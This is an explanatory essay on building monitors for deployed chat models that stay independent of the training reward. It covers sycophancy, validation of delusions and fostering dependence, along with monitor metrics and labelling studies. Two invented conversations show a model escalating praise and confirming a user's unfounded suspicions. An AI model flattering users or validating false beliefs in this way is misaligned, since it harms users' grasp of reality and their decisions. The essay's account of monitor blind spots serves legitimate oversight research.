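# Monitoring deployed chat models for harmful interaction patterns, independently of the reward that trained them

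## How a monitor can depend on the reward that trained the chat model

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers shape its behaviour largely by scoring its replies during training and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This score, called the reward signal, usually depends partly on what people like to read. After releasing the model, a developer may also run a monitor, a system that reads conversations and flags those that may be harmful.

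People tend to like agreement, so a reward that draws on their approval can teach a chat model sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. If the monitor judges replies by the same standard as the reward, it may miss the conversations that the reward made more common. How much the monitor and the reward have in common depends on how the developer builds each one.

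### How reward training works

A chat model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pre-trained model has a great deal of knowledge but no habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows a pre-trained model from Meta completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a gambling law and a note on the 2009 calendar. A model with the later training gives the name and the dates of office, then stops.

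Most of that change of manner starts with supervised fine-tuning: developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce text like them. Next comes the preference model. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same prompt, people compare them, and a second language model, often a copy of the first, learns to give each reply a number that predicts the comparisons. Under the usual statistical assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

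P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points to 88%. Such comparisons are cheap to collect, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that they may hide how strongly the rater felt. They also leave out the reason. A rater who chose a reply for its accuracy and a rater who chose it for its warmth leave the same mark in the data.

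In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually maximise the average score minus β times the model's drift from where it started this stage, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They penalise drift because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a model optimised hard enough on a proxy finds replies that score well without being good.

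Human comparisons are only one source of reward. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to judge which of two replies is less harmful, while people still label replies for helpfulness, as described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an online essay on using detectors of bad behaviour in training. Written principles make the standard explicit, but a model still has to apply them, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that feedback from an AI judge may carry over the judge's biases. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked, but no program exists to check whether a reply helped a lonely person.

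Commercial models learn from a mixture of signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things its reward signals are meant to measure: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, names a written constitution as the target of the later training and says that paid workers help by selecting preferred replies. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models, and in each round something learned from live conversations can enter the next reward.

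### What a monitor does after release

A monitor's output can be simple. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor run by Anthropic in which Claude itself, right after replying, receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds one sentence of explanation. This monitor targets misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. Other monitors look for harm to the user. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier on conversations where people sought personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude held its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found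 sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

A monitor can be built in the same way as a reward. A developer could make a monitor, though a poor one, by running the preference model over live conversations and flagging the low scores. The difference is that training uses the reward to change the chat model's parameters, whereas a monitor's score goes to a reviewer or an analyst, or triggers some action in the service, and is not meant to train the chat model.

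The reward and the monitor also tend to cover different stretches of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores single replies, whereas a harmful interaction pattern, such as validating a delusion or fostering dependence, builds up over a conversation.

In an invented conversation, an electrician tells a chat model that the gaps between prime numbers remind him of the distances between the planets. The model calls this an interesting observation and mentions that mathematicians have studied primes for centuries. He returns with a table in which several moons also fit the pattern, and the model calls it striking and says that few people would have noticed it. By the fifth message he has named the theory, and the model describes it as a framework that could change physics. By the ninth he wants to quit his job to write a book about it. He asks for help with his resignation letter,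 and the model praises his courage and drafts the letter.

Read alone, the opening reply is polite, and the last one gives an adult the help they asked for with a letter. The problem is that the praise and the stakes grow over the conversation, while the model never mentions that with enough planets and moons to choose from, some set of gaps was bound to match. A preference model that scores the ninth reply may well receive the earlier messages, which contain the evidence of this pattern. But raters are usually asked which reply is better, not where the whole conversation is heading.

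In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found some in which the model validated stories of persecution or grandiose spiritual identities in emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

### Four routes of dependence

A monitor can depend on the reward through the labels it learned from, the model used for monitoring, how developers use its results, and the incentives of the people who run it. In each case, the monitor can be more or less independent.

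The most direct link is through labels. If the developer trains the monitor on the comparisons that trained the preference model, both learn to treat warm replies to the electrician as good, and nothing in the monitor's training data corrects this. New labels help less if the same raters produce them under the same instructions. The monitor becomes more independent of the reward if people with clinical training judge whole conversations against a written definition of harm. Following up on what happened to users also helps, but it is expensive and rarely possible. Some overlap will remain even then, because a pleasant tone can reassure clinicians too.

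A monitor can also depend on the reward if it is the chat model itself or a close relative. It has then had the same or similar reward training, and what that training taught it about good replies may affect how it judges them. Anthropic tested one form of this by having Claude grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it in some cases that Claude had produced them and in others that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 graded the transcripts attributed to Claude more leniently by about 0.1 points out of 10. The effect is small, and the test measures only leniency caused by being told who wrote the text. It would not detect a preference for warm praise that applied equally to all authors.

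A monitor depends most closely on the chat model's reward in self-assessment, where the chat model judges its own conversation in the same context. A separate instance of the model has the same training but starts without that context. An older model from the same company was trained somewhat differently. A competitor's model was trained with a different reward, but probably on much of the same internet text. Even self-assessment can be useful. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Misuse is easier for a related model to judge, though, because safety training has generally taught it to treat such requests as bad. Sycophancy is harder because the reward may have favoured the reply that the monitor has to judge.

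A monitor that starts out independent can lose that independence when its verdicts influence training. Most directly, developers can lower the reward when the monitor flags a reply. They can also drop flagged conversations from the training data, write new training examples in response to them, or try several versions of a model and keep the one flagged least. All of these select, to very different extents, for a chat model that the monitor does not flag, which makes a clean verdict weaker evidence that the model is harmless. A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts developers never use, directly or indirectly, to train the model it watches. Anthropic has a related rule that its pre-release alignment tests, except where marked, share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. The rule still allows people to read the results and change the next training run, which the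 company reports doing when tests exposed faulty training tasks.

Finally, a monitor can depend on the reward through the organisation, if it judges a model by the same signal that trained it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Training had included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, the company tried the update on a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Management launched the update on the basis of the users' response, began withdrawing it on 28 April, days after release,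 and later called the launch decision wrong.

This was a launch review rather than a monitor of live conversations, but the same pressure applies to monitoring. A team whose budget or bonus depends on satisfaction scores has a reason to set the monitor's threshold high, or to explain away flags on conversations that users enjoyed, even though users sometimes approve of harmful replies. A separate reporting line reduces this pressure. Monitoring by an outside body with its own funding reduces it further, though that body may still need the company's permission to see any conversations.

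All of these routes can correlate the monitor's failures with the reward's. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this correlation as the real question behind whether a measure counts as held out. As an invented example, suppose the reward signal fails to penalise 10% of harmful conversations and the monitor also misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of harmful conversations escape both, but if they coincide, 10% do and the monitor adds nothing. Harm that both miss is a shared blind spot. Since training has already made the penalised harms rarer, the deployed model's remaining harms will tend to be the kind the reward let through, so a monitor needs to do well on those. A good average over all kinds of harm can hide poor performance on them.

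### How to measure detection

The standard measures are calculated from counts. The table below shows the counts for a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor that flags 78% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. That rate of harm is close to the upper limit that Sharma and colleagues give for severe distortion of reality.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
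|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,077 | 98,923 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 78/100, or 78%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag, here 98,901/99,900, or 99%; the remaining 1% is the false-positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 78/1,077, or about 7%, so a reviewer would find about thirteen false alarms for every real case.

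Positive predictive value depends on how common the harm is, so it can't be calculated from the other two measures alone. If 9% of conversations were harmful, matching the rate of sycophancy in the guidance study, 89% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues report the 78% and 1% figures for self-assessment on Claude Fable 5. They compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, so 78% is the share of that classifier's flags that self-assessment also raised (94% for the high-priority ones). A conversation that both systems missed counts as a correct pass, so agreement between them cannot reveal a blind spot they share.

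Most monitors give each conversation a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

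A related measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless cases in units of their standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal spread σ, the two measures are interchangeable. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then itself bell-shaped, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ, so the chance that it exceeds zero is

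AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. A d′ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. The formula is only approximate for a language model that grades from 1 to 10 and puts nearly every conversation at 1 or 2.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at thresholds that are practical for a live service. Under the bell-curve assumption, the monitor in the table has a d′ of about 3.1 and an AUROC of 0.986, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92, held to the same 1% false-positive rate, would catch only about 37% of the harmful conversations.

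All of these figures also depend on someone having sorted the conversations into the two rows of the table. If they were sorted by user approval, a satisfied electrician's conversation would go in the harmless row, and a monitor that didn't flag it would have slightly higher specificity.

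## Defining the harmful patterns and labelling them without relying on user approval

Labellers sorting conversations into harmful and harmless need a definition that two of them, reading separately, would apply in the same way. Words such as "manipulative" or "unhealthy" are too vague for this, so researchers break a harm down into signs that a labeller can point to in the text, write rules for doubtful cases and measure how often the labellers agree.

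Simple percentages overstate agreement when the harm is rare, because labellers who hardly ever flag anything will match most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at their usual rate but at random. Two labellers who each flag one conversation in ten would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they actually agree on 90%, κ is only 0.44. A κ of 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of labellers.

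### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues define harm by whether a conversation disempowers the user, regardless of whether the user liked it. A conversation is disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chat model could convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above ecology, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

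The researchers rate each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate and confirming a delusion is severe. For value judgments and actions, the rating rises as the user hands over more of their moral judgments or decisions. They also rate four amplifying factors: treating the model as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Distortion was more common where these factors were stronger, but they are not harms in themselves. People reasonably defer to doctors, for example.

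Much of the rubric deals with borderline cases. Faulty code does not count as a harmful pattern, and neither does role-play that the user understands to be role-play. Tarot cards are harmless as a prompt for reflection but not as a reason to stop taking medicine. A confident statement about what another person secretly feels counts as a factual claim, because it could be false and the model cannot verify it.

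A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did after closing the chat, so the researchers mainly measure potential harm, where the conversation could plausibly distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. They record actual harm only when the text contains evidence of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or coming back to express regret.

The 1.5 million conversations come from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out the irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,000. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, and somewhat lower rates for value judgments and actions. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Evidence of actual harm was rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, with no cases for value judgments. The researchers think these rates are probably lower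 bounds, since many users who come to regret something never return to say so.

Potential harm also varied by topic. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If a monitor sampled all conversations equally, much of its sample would therefore come from topics where these harms are least common.

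There is little evidence that others would apply the rubric in the same way. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. On a four-level scale, though, a labeller who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". With only one human labeller, the test also could not show whether two people would agree.

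### Emotional reliance and delusion

Two other studies used donated conversations and had several people label the same material. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and some of the logs came from relatives.

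| | Sharma and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1.5 million random Claude.ai conversations | 114 transcripts from 110 adults | 391,562 messages from 19 users |
| Categories | 3 distortions, 4 amplifying factors | 14 reliance behaviours, 35 harms | 28 message codes |
| What gets a label | The conversation | Each turn, read in context | Each message, read with the three before it |
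| Agreement between people | Not measured | Median alpha 0.76 | Fleiss's kappa 0.61 |

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish reliance from harm. Their reliance behaviours include turning to the companion for comfort, letting it decide whether a feeling is justified, and saying that nobody else understands. They count something as a harm only if it has some link to the companion. Sadness because the companion seems to have stopped caring counts, but sadness about losing a job doesn't count merely because the user mentions it.

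The researchers found reliance behaviours in 72 of the 114 transcripts and harm in 12. On the visible evidence, a monitor that treated any sign of reliance as harmful would be wrong about at least five in six of the transcripts it flagged. The most widespread behaviour was treating the companion as a real social partner. Of the behaviours that language models could detect adequately, it was the hardest to detect, perhaps because it looks so much like ordinary friendliness. The researchers recommend watching for recurring combinations, such as deference together with distress. They also warn that a false alarm can do harm if it leads the service to disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive.

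The sample is small, and the five labellers came from computer science and communication, not clinical practice. The counts miss harm that users never mentioned in the chat.

Moore and colleagues studied people already known to have been harmed, so their results describe severe cases. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of 560. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages.

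The reliability of the automatic labels varied widely between codes. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. Gemini's agreement with the human labellers on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was 0.08, barely better than chance. The paper also gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence in response to violent thoughts.

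The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Many of the 28 codes also occur in harmless conversations, and the researchers say the codes describe delusional chats but cannot distinguish them from others. A developer can use the codes as a list of signs to look for, but would also need ordinary conversations to learn which signs distinguish the harmful ones.

People can disagree about labels even when they use the same precise definition. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) counts a message as endorsing a delusion if it appears to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and figures of speech. Three people applying this definition reached a kappa of 0.60 on chatbot messages and 0.53 on user messages.

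### Why labellers need the whole conversation

Reliance behaviours appeared in 63% of the companion transcripts but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so someone shown a single turn would usually see no sign of them. OpenAI has likewise described signs of risk as subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

In an invented conversation of ten turns, each a message and a reply, a man asks how long to wait before texting his sister again after she has not answered two texts. The model suggests a few days and says she may be busy. In the second turn he mentions that she was short with him at a party, and the model sympathises. In the third he wonders whether she resents a loan he had from their mother, and the model says this is possible. In the fourth he says he has noticed her comment on a cousin's photo, and the model says this fits someone who is keeping her distance.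 In the fifth the model helps him word a friendly text.

The sister answers that work has been frantic. In the sixth turn he asks whether to believe her, and the model says people often blame work when they are avoiding a subject. In the seventh he suspects her of turning their mother against him, and the model says this would explain why his mother sounded cool on the phone. In the eighth he is relieved that someone finally sees it, and the model tells him his instincts have been right. In the ninth he asks whether he can skip the family holiday, and the model says he is entitled to protect his peace. In the tenth the model writes a text telling his sister and mother that he isn't coming and wants no contact for now.

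A labeller who sees each reply with only the message before it might mark the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth as mild and the other six as harmless. The guesses about the sister are hedged, the eighth reply looks like a compliment, and the last two respect an adult's decision. A monitor that flags a conversation only when a reply is marked at least moderate would not flag this one.

Reading the whole conversation changes the label. Under the rubric of Sharma and colleagues, a sustained pattern of mild distortions counts as moderate. This conversation has four in twenty messages, which the rubric treats as a high density. The man never questions the model's interpretation, and the model explains away the only evidence against it. The hedged wording keeps the conversation below severe, so the label is moderate potential for distorted beliefs. Whether actual harm occurred remains unknown unless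 he comes back and says he sent the text.

A second labeller might consider the eighth reply harmless, but the remaining three instances in twenty messages are still a high density, so the two labellers would agree about the conversation as a whole. They do not need to know whether the sister is really angry, because the fault is that the model built up a case about her private feelings that it could not check.

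Some patterns don't show up even in a full transcript of one conversation. Nguyen and colleagues found only one case of compulsive return to the companion, and they point out that recognising it takes evidence from several sessions. Labellers who see one conversation at a time will miss users who ask for the same reassurance every night.

### Where the labels can come from

Clinicians can recognise signs of illness that most users and developers would overlook, but they don't always agree. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians for *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and those who rated replies agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If each had approved half of the replies, that would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

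Training and a tighter rubric seem to help raters agree. The clinicians who rated conversations for *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, first rated five practice transcripts and discussed their disagreements with the organisers one by one. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes early work on a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, clinicians gave matching ratings in only 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the question. The AI judge was also far more lenient, giving the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. A later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations and found a reliability of 0.77. The two studies used different measures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

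Agreement can be higher still when the task is narrow. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers and mental health professionals wrote criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and human raters using these criteria agreed almost perfectly. The raters judged replies to prompts based on published case descriptions, which is easier than following a long conversation.

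Written specifications turn such judgments into rules that other people, or a language model, can apply. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters agreed on 85 of 94 items about whether a reply avoided reinforcing harmful beliefs (kappa 0.72). The rules can also have raters note small observations before giving an overall verdict. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), two language models judged whether conversations had gone wrong. Their kappa was 0.62 when they judged the transcripts directly and 0.84 when they judged from a list of signs already noted turn by turn, such as the user expressing frustration. Part of this gain may be artificial, because both models read the same list and would both miss anything absent from it.

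Labels based on clinicians' judgment or a written specification can still depend on the reward signal. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach ChatGPT how to respond in sensitive conversations and to track how well it does. Its clinicians also had overlapping roles, with some writing ideal replies and some rating the models' replies. Training and monitoring could therefore both miss a harm that the guides omit, unless the monitor's labels come from other clinicians working from a separate definition.

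Users sometimes express regret after seeing the consequences of a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". This regret is strong evidence of harm that a rating given at the time would have missed, but it depends on the user realising what happened. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude validated still held those beliefs, and users generally gave conversations of this kind more thumbs-up than average. A lack of regret is therefore only weak evidence that a conversation was harmless.

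### Searching by the user's mood

A change in a user's mood appears sooner than regret, often within the same conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, then to judge whether something the model did might have caused the change. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

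In one case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it, until the user told it to stop. Any one of these offers would have been fine on its own. In another, a user asked for ways to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly harsh ones. The search found this conversation because the user became anxious about the girl's response, although the Model Spec rule at issue protects the girl.

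Stronger models judged conversations better when OpenAI tested three of its models on a set in which problems were deliberately over-represented. Each model rated severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 did best, followed by the older o3 and then the even older o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings.

OpenAI uses sentiment to choose which conversations to examine, not to reward the chat model. Rewarding the model for keeping users in a good mood would encourage sycophancy, and sentiment would then reveal fewer problems, as with any monitor whose results feed into training. Sentiment only has to work better than picking conversations at random, because the judge still compares what the model did with a separate standard.

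If the user's mood worsens in only a small share of conversations, searching just those conversations would miss most violations, even if violations are twice as common there as elsewhere. For example, if mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain about 10% of all violations (0.05 × 2 out of 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1). The other 90% would be in conversations where the user's mood held steady or improved.

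Potts and Sudhof found a similar gap in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the conversations that failed, or 50% excluding conversations with only one user message. Potts and Sudhof estimate that a monitor relying on complaints, corrections or negative sentiment would catch 12% of failures. These figures don't carry over directly to emotional harm, because most of the failures were task failures, such as confident wrong answers, and language models did the labelling. OpenAI's judges also look for shifts in tone that are subtler than an open complaint.

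The gap may well be wider for validated delusions, flattery and growing dependence, because users often enjoy these conversations. The man with the silent sister ends up relieved and grateful, so a search for worsening mood would probably miss him. To find cases like his, a developer has to label some conversations in which the user seems content, and sample more heavily from subjects such as relationships and health, where potential harm is more common.

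## Testing whether the training reward can see the harm

A developer can use labelled conversations to check whether the training reward scores harmful replies below harmless ones. If it doesn't, a monitor built on that reward will miss the harm or even score harmful replies above harmless ones. Even if it does, training removes much of the harm that the reward can detect, so the reward is less useful for monitoring the trained model than the test suggests.

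### A reward that favours the harm

Suppose the reward for a reply is

R = Q + bH,

where Q is the reply's quality, H is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and b is a bonus that harmful replies receive because people enjoy them. Let Q follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rewards of harmful and harmless replies then form two bell curves a distance b apart, so by the formula that links d′ to AUROC, a random harmful reply outscores a random harmless one with probability Φ(b/√2). With b = 0.3 this is Φ(0.212), or 58%.

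A monitor that flags low rewards therefore ranks the two replies correctly only 42% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.42 and worse than chance. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless replies, it flags about 0.4% of harmful ones. Flagging high rewards instead would raise the AUROC to 0.58, but at the same false-positive rate it would catch only 2% of harmful replies, and reviewers would spend their time reading the model's best replies.

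Training on this reward also makes the harm more common. Developers penalise drift from the starting model with strength β, and usually measure that drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At the exact optimum, training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), which multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by e^(b/β). With b = 0.3 and β = 0.2, those odds rise by a factor of 4.5, so harmful replies would go from 1% of all replies to 4.3%. The AUROC would still be 0.42, because training raises the scores of harmful and harmless replies equally.

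This example assumes that quality and harm are unrelated and that the bonus is the same everywhere. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result. For any reward R, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(R/β) among the starting model's replies. Under light optimisation, comparing the average reward of replies with and without the behaviour is enough to predict whether it will become more common. Under strong optimisation, a few harmful replies with very high scores can make the behaviour more common even if harmful replies score lower on average. The increase is small when the starting model almost never produces the behaviour.

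### A reward that has removed the harm it catches

Now suppose the reward penalises most of the harmful replies, say 900 of the 1,000 that a chat model produces in a large sample before reinforcement learning. Training removes those 900. If the developer then uses the reward as a monitor, it misses the 100 that remain, because it never penalised them. A second monitor with a sensitivity of 60%, whose errors are unrelated to the reward's, catches 60 of the 100. But a developer who compared the two on replies collected before training would have chosen the reward, because its sensitivity on those replies was 90%.

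In practice, training is less thorough. Another part of the reward may outweigh the penalty, or the training prompts may not include the long conversations in which the harm develops. If a tenth of the penalised replies remain after training, the deployed model produces 190 harmful replies and the reward catches 90 of them, or 47%. If a sixth remain, it catches 150 of 250, or 60%, the same as the second monitor. If more than a sixth remain, the reward is the better monitor again.

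The second monitor may also catch less than its average share of the harm that the reward misses. If its errors overlap with the reward's and it catches only 20% of that harm, it finds 20 replies rather than 60. Training can also produce harmful replies that weren't in the original sample, and these will tend to have high rewards because training selected them.

A language model trained much like the preference model can be more useful as a monitor if it is given a different question. It might favour the same warm reply in a comparison but still answer correctly when asked whether the user now believes something false. The calculation above applies to reusing the preference model's score, and only partly to reusing the model itself.

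### Which replies people's ratings favour

The simplest source of reward is the thumbs-up button. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, sampling about 43,000 from each full month. They assessed each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all the conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The pattern was similar across subject areas.

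Where there was evidence of actual harm, the thumbs-up rate was again above average when users had adopted a false belief. It was much lower when they had acted or judged against their own values, which they often regretted. A monitor based on thumbs-down ratings would therefore find some of the people who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, but would tend to miss those who still held a false belief when they left.

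If users gave a thumbs-up to 85% of harmful conversations and 80% of harmless ones, and a thumbs-down to the rest (invented figures), flagging every thumbs-down as harmful would give an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.15 − 0.20)/2 = 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

This evidence is limited because only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less harmful reply at the same point. Timing may also explain part of the difference. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 74% in late 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and the share of conversations with potential for distortion also rose, especially after May 2025. These conversations therefore come disproportionately from months with a higher overall thumbs-up rate, so comparing them with the average for the whole period could exaggerate the difference by up to about four points.

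Developers more often train preference models on comparisons between replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public sets of these comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website voted on replies. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. A language model rated how far each reply validated the user's claim and judged whether the claim deserved validation. On 92% of 299 examples, its verdict on whether the reply agreed inappropriately was the same as that of most human labellers.

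The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more validating one than the less validating one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

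Overall, the preference for validation is modest, and some of it is deserved, because a reply should agree with a correct claim. This weakens the common explanation that chat models flatter people simply because raters like flattery. But for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more validating reply 62% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to the 58% in the first example above. The Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred less validating replies to the same kind of claim.

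This difference may be partly due to who rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer replies that share it. The higher figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, is consistent with this, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings are especially risky, since they always come from the person in the conversation.

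### Which replies preference models favour

Counting how often raters prefer agreement doesn't fully predict what a preference model will learn. If the model fits the raters exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds of the comparisons, so one-sided results count heavily. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply with 60% probability in nine out of ten pairs, but with 1% probability in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so the model gives correcting replies a slightly higher average score.

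Shapira and colleagues measured this gap in publicly available preference models. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a false answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

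The gap also predicted how optimisation would affect sycophancy. The researchers sampled several replies to each prompt from a model not trained with reinforcement learning and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on prompts where the preference model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The prompts were questions with known answers, so the result may not carry over to advice about a marriage or a supposed conspiracy.

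Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test closer to those subjects, using an Anthropic preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a harmful reply, such as a suspicion the model could confirm or a decision it could make for the user. A smaller Claude model, instructed to validate and direct the user, answered each conversation ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported a distortion.

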